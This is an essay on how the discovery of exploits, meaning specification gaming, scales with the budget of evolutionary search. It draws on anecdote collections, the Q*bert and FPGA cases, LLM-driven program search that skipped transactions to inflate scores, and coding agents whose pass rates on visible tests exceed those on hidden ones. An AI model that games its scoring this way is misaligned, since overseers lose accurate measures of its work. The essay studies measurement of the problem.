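# Measuring how the discovery of exploits scales with the budget of an evolutionary search

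## Evolutionary search, its budget and what counts as an exploit

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that imitates breeding. Engineers use one when they cannot write down a good design directly but can write a program that gives any proposed design a number. The design might be a robot's gait, a lens or a piece of software. The program that scores it is the *fitness function*. The algorithm works as a loop:

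1. Create a starting population of N candidates, at random or from existing designs.
2. Score every candidate with the fitness function. One scoring of one candidate is an *evaluation*.
3. Select: copy or keep the candidates with higher scores and discard the rest.
4. Vary: make new candidates by changing the survivors at random (mutation) or by joining parts of two survivors (crossover).
5. Return to step 2 with the new population. Each pass is a *generation*. After G generations the algorithm stops, usually returning the best-scoring candidate.

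Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, used this loop in 1994 to evolve creatures in a simulated physical world. Their bodies were connected blocks, and small neural networks drove the joints. A population typically held 300 creatures, the top fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. For movement on land, Sims scored each creature on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid. They gained speed by falling over at the start of the simulation, and some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. Falling scored well, so selection copied the creatures that fell. Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature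 settle before scoring began. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the page for his film of the project, Sims describes some of the outtakes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating", though the creatures had no notion of cheating.

The falling creatures show how the proxy score can differ from the true objective. The *proxy score* is the number that the search maximises, here average velocity. The *true objective* is what the designer wanted, measured by something the search has no access to. An *exploit* is a candidate that gains proxy score through a flaw in the scoring or the environment without the matching gain on the true objective. A surprising solution is not necessarily an exploit. Sims accepted creatures that rocked themselves forward by waving one appendage in the air, because they did travel. Also measuring velocity over the next ten seconds would distinguish these creatures from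 the falling ones, because a fallen creature has no height left to convert into speed.

### Ways of counting the budget

The *search budget* is the most that a search may use, and it needs a stated unit. The loop itself has two settings, population size and number of generations, and their product is roughly the number of evaluations. Sims's longer runs, with 300 creatures for 100 generations, used about 30,000 evaluations.

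The same evaluation budget can be split differently between population size and number of generations. A budget of 100,000 evaluations can mean 10 candidates for 10,000 generations or 1,000 candidates for 100 generations. The first search starts from only ten random designs but has thousands of generations to modify their descendants, while the second samples far more random designs but has little time to build on them. A loophole that a random design might hit by luck, such as being tall, should therefore be easier to find with a large population, and one that takes a long series of small changes should be easier to find with many generations. A researcher who reports a tenfold increase in evaluations needs to say which setting changed.

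Some searches do not fit the formula N × G exactly. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each run starts with 16 programs and adds four in each of 12 rounds, for a total of 64 *proposals* (candidate programs from the model).

The search budget also depends on the number of independent runs. A *run* is one execution of the loop from its own random seed, and researchers often launch several and keep the best result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, gave each of three search strategies 40 runs of 200 iterations on each task, or 8,000 proposals. They then looked for the best way to divide a tenth of that budget into runs. On a task that scores schedulers for a language-model server, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36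 runs of 22.

Evaluations are a convenient unit because their count does not depend on the machine, programming language, compiler or coding style. *COCO* (2016), a platform for comparing numerical optimisers, counts runtime in evaluations for this reason. Machine time is harder to compare across hardware. One of Sims's runs of 100 generations might have taken about three hours on a 32-processor computer of 1994, which is of little help in planning a run today. However, evaluations within a run can take different amounts of compute. For example, Sims stopped simulating creatures that were not moving, or that were doing somewhat worse than the weakest of the previous survivors.

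The evaluation count is a poor measure of budget when producing a candidate takes more computation than scoring it, as it can when a language model writes the candidates. Models read and write text in *tokens*, short fragments of words, and the number of tokens processed is a fair measure of the work. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs and found that one proposal used between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on strategy and task. Later proposals used more because the prompt includes the current program and part of the archive of past programs, and both grow. On one task, two strategies with equal numbers of proposals differed by a factor of 1.9 in tokens. Counting calls to the model removed only about a twelfth of the variation. An exploit rate that climbs steeply against proposals may therefore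 climb more gently against tokens, and two studies that use different units can appear to give conflicting results for the same behaviour.

### Four questions in one

The claim that more search produces more exploits runs together four questions, each with its own measurement.

The *exploit rate* is the share of runs at a stated budget in which an exploit appears. The denominator has to include runs in which no exploit appeared, and it has to count individual runs, not whole campaigns. In the first of their two papers, Oved and colleagues used a task in which programs schedule 300 transactions and score higher the sooner the schedule finishes. The validity check never tested whether a schedule included every transaction. Two of the 40 runs of one strategy, AdaEvolve, ended with a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300. The exploit rate was therefore 5%, even though the best result across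 all 40 runs was the exploit. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing the exploit with one run and about a 15% chance with three.

The speed of discovery can be measured by the budget spent before the first exploit, which can be surprisingly small. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to need many generations, but it produced near-perfect scores almost at once because a numerical overflow made enormous forces register as zero. A run that ends without an exploit still provides information about timing, since its discovery time must exceed the budget. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. Optimisation research uses a similar measure, adopted in a companion paper on performance assessment also titled *COCO* (2016): the number of evaluations needed to reach a preset target,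 which here would be the first exploit.

Counting candidates does not show how many distinct exploits the search found, because many candidates can use the same one. In the worst run on the transaction task, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. Lehman and colleagues include an anecdote from program repair in which one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its peers.

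How bad is the exploit that the search returns? This is *severity*, and it can change while the exploit rate stays where it is.

### Discovery and takeover

*Discovery* is the first time any evaluated candidate uses an exploit, whether or not the search keeps that candidate. *Takeover* occurs if selection then copies the exploit until it fills the population and becomes the output. An exploit can be discovered without taking over. It may score below the best honest candidate, so that selection doesn't favour it, or it may be broken by mutation or lost by chance during selection.

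A population can often lose even its best candidate by chance. Rudolph's *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* analyses methods that replace one candidate at a time. One of them draws two candidates at random and copies the better one over a randomly chosen member of the population. If the population starts with a single copy of its best candidate, that candidate dies out in almost half of all runs. Under this rule, a study that looked only at final populations would miss nearly half of the discoveries, even when the exploit had the highest score. Many common methods never lose their best candidate, and for those the useful quantity is how long takeover lasts.

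Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, introduced this quantity as *takeover time*, the number of generations that selection needs to spread the best candidate from one copy to nearly the whole population. They worked it out for tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws s candidates at random, copies the best of them into the next generation, and repeats until that generation is full. For a population of N the time is approximately (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s. With tournaments of two, the formula gives these values for four shapes of a 100,000-evaluation run:

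| Population size (N) | Generations (G) | Takeover time, in generations | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.8 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.8 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16.5 | longer than the run |

The formula ignores mutation and crossover, so it gives only the rough scale of takeover time in real populations. In a long, narrow run, takeover is nearly instantaneous, and an exploit can displace every honest candidate unless it appears at the very end. In the widest shape, the run ends before takeover is complete, so honest candidates would remain in the population. The output may still be an exploit, because one copy is enough when the algorithm returns its best scorer.

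Measuring how often a search discovers exploits takes more record-keeping than measuring how often its final output contains one. Oved and colleagues audited the transaction task by re-running programs and counting the transactions each one placed. To save work, they re-ran only candidates that would have become the new leader, about six per run instead of the two hundred a full check would have needed. The best program failed this check in three of 120 runs. The discovery rate could be higher than this rate for final outputs, because a candidate can skip transactions without ever becoming the leader.

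### Severity and the proxy–true gap

An exploit's severity is how much worse it does on the true objective than the best honest candidate. The *proxy–true gap* is a single candidate's proxy score minus its true score, on a common scale. Researchers often report the gap because they can calculate it without an honest candidate. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), for example, coding agents write software against a visible set of tests, and the gap is the software's pass rate on those tests minus its pass rate on a hidden set.

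Two exploits can have nearly equal gaps even when one is six times as severe as the other. Suppose the best honest candidate has a true score of 65 out of 100. Exploit A has a proxy score of 98 and a true score of 60, so its gap is 38 and its severity is 5. Exploit B has a proxy score of 71 and a true score of 35, so its gap is 36 and its severity is 30.

The gap also depends on how the scores are scaled. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every proxy score changes the gap but not the ranking of candidates, so the search picks the same winner. He also describes a revised prompt that raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Nothing was lost compared with the old prompt, though perhaps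 something was compared with an honest improvement that the same effort might have found. The gap can also grow with more search even when the scoring has no exploitable flaw, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates.

Sometimes an exploit's score and a true score have no common scale. On the transaction task, the best legitimate program that Oved and colleagues found scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best scored 4,973 but left out about 45 of the 300 transactions, and AdaEvolve's scored 21,277 but left out 297. Subtracting a true score from these makes no sense, because a schedule that omits transactions has no meaningful speed for all 300. Severity can instead be measured by the share of transactions left out, about 15% for OpenEvolve's program and 99% for AdaEvolve's. An exploit rate would count the two programs the same.

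The baseline for severity also changes during a search. Early on, the best honest candidate is poor, so accepting an exploit instead loses little. After a hundred more generations, the honest candidates may have improved, and accepting the same exploit then loses more. A report of severity against budget should state whether it compares the exploit with the best honest candidate found so far or with the best one known from any run.

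### Three answers that data could separate

As the budget grows, the exploit rate could plausibly keep rising, level off, or fall because honest solutions catch up. Distinguishing these cases requires two curves. D(B) is the share of runs that have discovered an exploit by budget B, and F(B) is the share whose output at budget B is an exploit.

D(B) cannot fall when a researcher extends the same runs, because a discovery made by 10,000 evaluations still counts at 100,000. The third account can therefore only concern F(B), or severity. D(B) could fall between separate runs with different population sizes, since the larger run does not contain the smaller one.

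The rising account predicts that both curves are still climbing at the largest budget tested. The levelling-off account predicts that D(B) flattens. A plateau at 40% would mean that the other runs had settled somewhere from which more search of the same kind does not reach the loophole, whereas a plateau at 100% means only that every run has already found it. The falling account predicts that F(B) peaks and then declines. A log of the best candidate at regular checkpoints would show whether individual runs return an exploit at one budget and an honest candidate at a larger one.

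A reversal can only happen if an honest solution can outscore the exploit. The transaction program that skipped 297 of 300 transactions scored almost five times as much as the best honest program, and an honest schedule seems unlikely to close that gap. OpenEvolve's milder exploit was only 13% ahead, and a better scheduler might conceivably make up the difference. Takeover also makes reversals less likely, because a population made up entirely of copies of an exploit has no honest candidate left to improve.

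Zhao and colleagues tested the catching-up hypothesis with agents that revise one program or a tree of programs instead of breeding a population. They reasoned that if later steps turned brittle early programs into coherent ones, the gap should shrink with more steps. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the gap among the worst tenth of cases often grew. This counts against the idea that longer search generally closes the gap. It does not settle the exploit rate, because the gap does not distinguish a program whose features fail to work together from one that memorises the test inputs in a table.

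The first two accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because a curve that is flat between 10,000 and 100,000 evaluations may rise again at ten million if the larger search finds a rarer loophole that the smaller ones missed. A claim that the rate has levelled off therefore holds only for the range of budgets tested.

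## Collections of exploits remembered by practitioners

Most published accounts of exploits in evolutionary search are anecdotes in which a researcher runs a search, finds something absurd at the top of the ranking, changes the scoring and later tells colleagues. A few mention how long the search had been running, so a large enough collection looks as if it could show whether exploits become more common as budgets grow.

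### How two collections came together

Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by sending a call to the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that studies evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the stories are first-hand, and anyone with a good one had a reason to send it.

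Experienced researchers already knew many such stories from talks and conversation, but few had been published. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons for this. Surprise seemed too subjective for a scientific paper, the surprising result usually had nothing to do with the research question, and papers conventionally describe only the final successful experiments.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* sorts its anecdotes into four categories, two of which consist mostly of exploits. One is *misspecified fitness functions*, where the score doesn't measure what the experimenter wanted. For example, an evolved lens system scored twice as well as designs that an earlier paper had described as likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The other is *unintended debugging*, where the search finds a fault in software or hardware. In a student tournament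 of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many matches by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their map of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The remaining two categories are valid solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble biology.

The anecdotes appear under 27 headings, 11 of them in the two exploit categories. Not all 11 contain a clear exploit. In one, a simulator bug had disabled a robot arm's main motor, and the evolved controller still reached its target by whipping the elbow around so that inertia turned the whole robot. The controller did what the researchers had asked, though under conditions they had not intended.

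Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, keeps the other well-known collection, a spreadsheet of "specification gaming" examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Anyone can submit an example through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it is a clear hack rather than just a surprising or poor solution. The list started with 30 examples in April 2018 and had around 60 by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy from April 2024, has 62.

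Her list is broader than the other collection because it covers any kind of optimisation. About two dozen of the 62 entries come from evolutionary search or simulated life, and most of the others come from reinforcement learning, in which a single system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The sources range from journal papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner. Seventeen of the entries describe cases that Lehman and colleagues also report, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

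### The budget information in the anecdotes

The spreadsheet has columns for the title, description, authors and sources of each example, but none for the search budget or the number of runs. The anecdotes in the other collection contain a little more:

| Case | What the anecdote gives about the budget |
|---|---|
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Near-perfect scores "almost immediately" |
| GenProg (program repair), deleted answer files | Many perfect scores at once, "after several generations" |
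| Krcah's jumping creatures | Tall, motionless towers appeared "occasionally" |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Replication rates constant at first, rising later |
| Robot arm with a disabled motor | Five times as long as in earlier experiments |
| Thompson's tone-detecting circuit | 5,000 generations |
| Q\*bert, an Atari game | A limit of 100,000 frames per game, nothing on the search |

None of these seven gives a population size or the number of runs. Only Thompson's circuit comes with a number of generations, and Lehman and colleagues classify it as a valid solution.

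The collection contains one proper rate, but it is for a feature the researchers wanted. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to see whether a complex logical function would appear, and it did in about half of their replicate populations. They could report a rate because they had planned the replicates to measure one.

### The runs behind Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson evolved the configuration of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections users can change. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal using 100 logic cells and no clock. The search tested every candidate on the real chip. It ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Each evaluation took five seconds, and the run took two to three weeks.

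Thompson's circuit became famous because some cells with no wired path to the output still affected it, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The 5,000 generations in the anecdote are the length of the run, not the time to discovery. On an oscilloscope, the best circuit's output looked perfect at generation 3,500, though the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run for about another thousand generations without any visible change, and he calls his choice of the circuit from generation 5,000 arbitrary. He analysed only that circuit, so the unwired cells could have started to matter at almost any point in the run.

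The number of runs is harder to recover. Thompson describes one run in detail and mentions an unstated number of earlier experiments that failed because the scoring checked only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. Those experiments used a different fitness function, so they would not belong in the same denominator even if their number were known.

The anecdote leaves out a real exploit in the project. The fitness function compared the average output voltage during the two signals. Small errors in the measuring circuit depended on frequency, so a useless candidate that passed its input to its output earned a positive score. Thompson found that the search got stuck on such candidates, and he added two calibration constants that reduced their score to zero. He mentions this in passing and gives no count of runs or generations.

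Whether the final circuit is an exploit depends on the true objective. Thompson wanted to let evolution use the physics of the silicon freely, and by that standard the circuit is a success. An engineer who wanted a design for mass production would object that it depended on its surroundings. When Thompson loaded it into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Krakovna's list includes the circuit as specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues place it among the valid solutions, so their counts of exploits would differ on one of the best-documented cases.

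### The runs behind the Q*bert bug

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, which keeps one current network instead of a varied population. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played one game with each, and moved the network towards the average of the best 50.

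In one run, the search found a way of completing the first level that kept the game from moving on to the next. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's original developers did not know about the bug.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report scores at two budgets, equivalent to one hour and five hours on 800 processors. They did three runs with their own algorithm and three with a version of OpenAI's, and they replayed the resulting network from each run 30 times. It is therefore possible to estimate how often the output of a run used the bug:

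| Algorithm | One hour | Five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy of Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| OpenAI's version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The bug is easy to detect from the scores. At one hour the three networks from their own algorithm averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850, with no variation between replays. At five hours one network averaged 263,242 because 8 of its 30 replays used the bug, though the other 22 scored low. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

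These run counts are about the best the anecdotes provide, but they are still very weak evidence. With one exploit in three five-hour runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. With none in three one-hour runs, the one-hour rate could be as high as 71%. The observed increase is therefore compatible with a rate that rises, stays constant or even falls with longer runs.

The rate of 1 in 3 may be too high. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried five other values for the number of copies to average, with three runs each. If none of those 15 runs found the bug, the rate is 1 in 18. They chose 50 after comparing all six values, and a run that averaged 263,242 would have counted in its favour. The discovery rate could also be higher, because their figures cover only the networks that the runs returned.

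The same paper describes another way of scoring on Q*bert, in which the player repeatedly lures an enemy off the edge and jumps to its own death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the points for killing the enemy earn back the lost life. Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug stops the game from counting the death. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, this is arguably an ugly but legal strategy. The project therefore found one or two exploits, depending on which account is right and how strictly one defines an exploit.

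### From a run to the printed page

An exploit has to pass several filters before it appears in a collection, and each filter could change how the number of collected exploits varies with the size of the search.

An exploit enters these collections only if somebody notices it. In most of the famous cases, the score revealed it. Feldt grew suspicious because his scores were nearly perfect, and Krcah saw jumps almost ten times better than before. A modest exploit can pass for a good result, especially in a long search where legitimate candidates also score well. That would hide exploits in large searches and make a rising discovery rate look flatter. However, people may inspect the results of a large search more carefully, which would have the opposite effect. Noticing an exploit also depends on luck. Someone who watched a single replay of the Q*bert network would have had only a 27% chance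 of seeing the bug.

The exploit must also be a surprise. A loophole that appears in all 50 runs of a large search soon becomes familiar and produces one story, the same number as a loophole that appears in one of 50 small runs. Lehman and colleagues complain that researchers tend to collapse such surprises into a single data point. If exploits are more common in large searches, counting stories would make the trend look flatter than it is. The need for surprise also favours quick discoveries such as Feldt's.

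Practitioners forget exploits, and some retire before anyone asks about them. Computers have become much faster, so recent searches are generally larger than old ones, and they are also easier to remember. This would make exploits look more common at large budgets even if the rate were the same at every budget. Extreme exploits are probably easier to remember than mild ones, so if severity increases with budget, exploits from large searches would be further overrepresented.

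Somebody must also submit the exploit to the collection. Of the 62 entries in Krakovna's list, 34 cite a source from 2016 to 2019 and only one cites a later source. It is more plausible that people submitted recent examples while the list was new and widely discussed than that exploits became very common and then almost stopped while machine-learning budgets kept growing. In the forum thread *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a commenter reports a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". Submission could also distort a trend with budget because the largest searches often take place inside companies, which may not want to advertise their mistakes.

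Finally, editors of a "greatest hits" collection favor variety and entertainment, so the tenth creature that falls over instead of walking is unlikely to get in. Removing near-duplicates makes sense for readers, but measuring the rate of discovery requires counting them. If larger searches produce more repeats, this selection will hide the increase. An editor who prefers spectacular cases might hide it less, or exaggerate it.

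### Why the denominator decides the answer

The number of exploits in a collection doesn't show how likely a search is to produce one unless the number of runs is also known. Suppose that a collection contains 20 exploits from small searches and 40 from large ones. If researchers had carried out 1,000 small runs and 4,000 large ones, the rate would be 2% for small searches and 1% for large ones.

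The number of exploits in a collection is the product of three quantities:

remembered exploits = number of runs × exploit rate × share of exploits that reach the collection

The collection supplies only the left-hand side. The following table shows how the same 20 and 40 stories can support any trend, with the "share reported" being the share of exploits that reach the collection:

| Small runs | Large runs | Share reported, small | Share reported, large | Exploit rate, small | Exploit rate, large | Trend |
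|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | all | all | 2% | 1% | falls |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | all | all | 2% | 2% | flat |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | all | all | 2% | 4% | rises |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 4% | 10% | rises |

If every exploit reached the collection, the rate would rise only if there were fewer than twice as many large runs as small ones. The bottom row has the same numbers of runs as the top row, but the trend reverses because researchers report a smaller share of exploits from large searches. Counting the runs afterwards would therefore not be enough without also knowing how many exploits went unreported.

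The number of runs at each budget would have to be guessed. Small searches use less compute, so there are probably more of them, which would favour a rate that rises with budget. For example, if researchers spent the same total compute on small and large runs, and each large run used ten times as much as a small one, there might be 10,000 small runs and 1,000 large ones. The same stories, 20 from small runs and 40 from large ones, would then give rates of 0.2% and 4%. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a rise, but a factor of ten in the twentyfold difference comes from the assumed number of runs, and only a factor of two comes from the stories.

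### What the stories can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that an evolutionary search can find an exploit, and the collections contain many. They also show how varied exploits are. Searches have exploited errors in simulated collisions, the order in which an experimenter presented food and poison, and a test that accepted an empty list as correctly sorted.

In some of the stories, the evidence for the mechanism is quite convincing because the researcher removed the suspected flaw and the exploit disappeared. In one, evolved neural networks seemed to learn which objects were safe to eat while ignoring almost all of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by expecting the opposite of its last result. The exploit disappeared when the researchers randomised the order.

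A fix can also lead to another exploit. Krcah first scored his creatures on the highest point reached by their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and creatures evolved that balanced on a long pole and flipped it into the air as they fell. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the search broke a different physical law. The number of exploits in such projects depends partly on how many times the researchers patched the scoring and reran the search. A complete budget would have to include all of those searches, but they are not recorded in the stories.

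The collections also show that exploits do not always need much search, as with Feldt's aircraft brake. Experts also miss flaws, as Punch's colleagues did in an energy model they had thoroughly checked. In another project, researchers inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, using a standard measure from geology to score candidate layouts. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert said anyone with even slight experience of seismic data would know they were impossible.

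The collections can't be used to estimate how often searches find exploits, how that rate changes with budget, or which types of exploit are most common. Five of the 11 headings in the exploit categories concern misspecified fitness functions and six concern unintended debugging, but these counts reflect the editors' choices as much as what happens in searches. The collections are also weak evidence for comparing algorithms. Krakovna's list has more entries from reinforcement learning than from evolution, but this may only be because more of its contributors work on reinforcement learning. In the Q*bert experiment, the simpler evolution strategy found the blinking-platform bug in one of three runs and OpenAI's version found it in none of three, which is too few runs to rank them.

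### Are surprises common?

Lehman and colleagues argue that the diversity and abundance of the examples in their collection suggest that surprise in digital evolution "is common, rather than a rare exception". They add that experienced researchers know the phenomenon well, and that their collection contains only some of the existing stories.

There is a good case for part of this. Researchers' habits keep some exploits out of papers, so the true number must be larger than the published one. One call also drew ninety submissions, which is a lot for something researchers are said to find embarrassing.

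Exploits could be common among researchers but rare among runs. If a researcher carries out 200 runs and 1% of runs produce a noticeable exploit, the chance of seeing at least one is about 87%, so most researchers would have a story. Almost any rate above 1% would leave the same impression. The stories therefore support the claim that most practitioners will meet an exploit at some point, but they hardly narrow down the rate per run. They also don't show how the rate depends on budget, since a researcher can accumulate stories from many short runs as easily as from a few long ones.

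Many of the surprises are not exploits either. More than half of the headings in the collection concern valid solutions or parallels with biology.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. An open call for stories misses people who have nothing to report. A survey that included them would give a rate per researcher, but it would still depend on memory. Few people could say how many runs they had started in the past ten years, let alone how large each one was.

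### What a log would add

If the search program logs each run from the start, researchers don't have to rely on memory. When a run begins, the program can record the random seed, population size, planned number of generations and version of the fitness function. When it ends, the program can add the number of evaluations used and the reason for stopping. The log also keeps runs that crash, runs that a researcher abandons and runs in which nothing interesting happens. It therefore gives the number of runs at each budget, including those that nobody would think to mention.

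The program also needs to save candidates at regular intervals. Researchers usually recognise an exploit only later, and saved candidates let them test old runs for a newly discovered flaw. If Thompson had saved the circuits from every hundredth generation, he could have found out when the unwired cells began to affect the output. If he had recorded each change to his fitness function, he could have seen how many runs became stuck on the useless circuits before he calibrated the scoring.

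Much of this information existed at the time for the Q*bert runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reserved one processor to play two games with the current network after every update. The exploiting run's final network would have triggered the bug in at least one of two games about 46% of the time, so over many updates a score near a million would almost certainly have appeared in the log. The same check on the other runs would have shown whether any of them had found the bug and then lost it.

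Logging need not take much time. Thompson saved data for later analysis throughout his run of two to three weeks, and this took only a small part of that time. But logging does not identify flaws that nobody has recognised. It also does not make runs comparable, because researchers choose larger budgets for harder problems. Only a planned experiment that varies the budget on the same task can solve this.

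## What probability theory predicts about how often exploits are found

An experiment that varies the budget needs a baseline, the exploit rate that chance alone would produce at each budget. The simplest model treats every evaluation as an independent draw. Evaluations in an evolutionary search are not independent, but the model separates the effect of searching more from the effects of selection, population size and the shape of the problem.

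### Independent draws

Suppose that each evaluation has the same probability p of hitting an exploit, whatever happened earlier in the run. One evaluation misses with probability 1 − p, and n evaluations all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one exploit is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/10,000, the formula gives these values:

| Evaluations per run (n) | Runs with at least one exploit | Average number of exploits per run | Exploits per 10,000 evaluations |
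|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 1 |

The rate of exploits rises with budget when measured per run, but not when measured per evaluation. In these data, the share of runs that find an exploit climbs from about 10% to almost 100%, while the rate per evaluation stays at 1 in 10,000. The share of runs matters to someone deciding whether to trust the output of a long search. The rate per evaluation shows whether late evaluations are riskier than early ones, and in this model they are not.

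Suppose each evaluation finds an exploit with probability p, and a run has n evaluations. While n is much smaller than 1/p, doubling the budget almost doubles the share of runs that find an exploit. As n approaches 1/p, the share grows more slowly than the budget. After 1/p evaluations, 37% of runs have still found no exploit, and it takes about 3/p evaluations to bring that down to 5%.

Only the total number of evaluations matters in this model. Ten runs of 10,000 evaluations have the same chance of finding the exploit as one run of 100,000, and the split between population size and generations within a run makes no difference. Purely random search fits the model exactly, as does the first generation of an evolutionary search that starts from random candidates. If the exploit rate changes with population size while the number of evaluations stays fixed, selection must be responsible.

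### Many exploits of unequal difficulty

A scoring program can have several flaws, some much easier to hit than others. If exploit i has probability p_i per evaluation, the expected number of distinct exploits after n evaluations is the sum of their separate chances:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until something breaks. It borrows its statistics from ecology, where researchers catch insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they have missed. Each input corresponds to an insect and each bug to a species, and some species are very rare.

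The spread of the probabilities determines the shape of S(n). The table compares six exploits with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and so on down to 1/1,000,000 with six exploits that all have a probability of 1/1,000:

| Evaluations | Distinct exploits found, wide spread | Distinct exploits found, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
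| 100,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

In the equal-difficulty case, the search finds nearly every exploit between 100 and 10,000 evaluations. In the wide-spread case, where the probabilities are a factor of ten apart, each tenfold increase in budget adds about one exploit. At any budget n, the search has already found the exploits with probabilities well above 1/n and has little chance of finding those well below it, so only the exploit with a probability near 1/n is uncertain. If the probabilities were a factor of two apart, each doubling of the budget would add one exploit. Fuzzing experiments have measured roughly logarithmic discovery curves.

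The wide spread also adds a third meaning of "rate", the chance that the next evaluation reveals a new exploit, which Böhme calls the discovery probability. It falls from about 1 in 2,100 after 1,000 evaluations to about 1 in 218,000 after 100,000. As the budget grows, the share of runs with an exploit rises, while the share of evaluations that use one stays at about 11%, because the six probabilities add up to 0.11.

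The growth of S(n) can be faster or slower than logarithmic. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the search for software vulnerabilities with a discovery rate that falls as n^(−α), so a larger α means that new finds become harder more quickly. The total number of finds grows logarithmically when α = 1, approaches a ceiling when α is above 1, and grows as n^(1−α) when α is below 1. Drawing on earlier studies, they put α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for people who hunt bugs for rewards. At 0.4, a tenfold increase in effort multiplies the number of finds by about four. Lohn and Jackson point out that this growth cannot continue forever because real software has a finite number of vulnerabilities.

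### Pooling tasks of different difficulty

The same arithmetic can mislead a researcher who averages over tasks. Suppose the six widely spread probabilities belong to six separate tasks, each with one loophole. The average exploit rate over the tasks is 13% at 10 evaluations and climbs by about 16 points with every tenfold increase in budget, to 29%, 46%, 62%, 79% and then 94% at a million. None of the six tasks shows this steady climb, because each task's exploit rate goes from about 10% to almost 100% within a hundredfold increase in budget and is nearly flat before and after.

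Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied a real case of this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data in which language models from the Pythia family made many independent attempts at each of 128 maths problems. On every problem, the chance that all attempts failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as 1 − (1 − p)^n predicts. But the average of this chance over the problems followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor.

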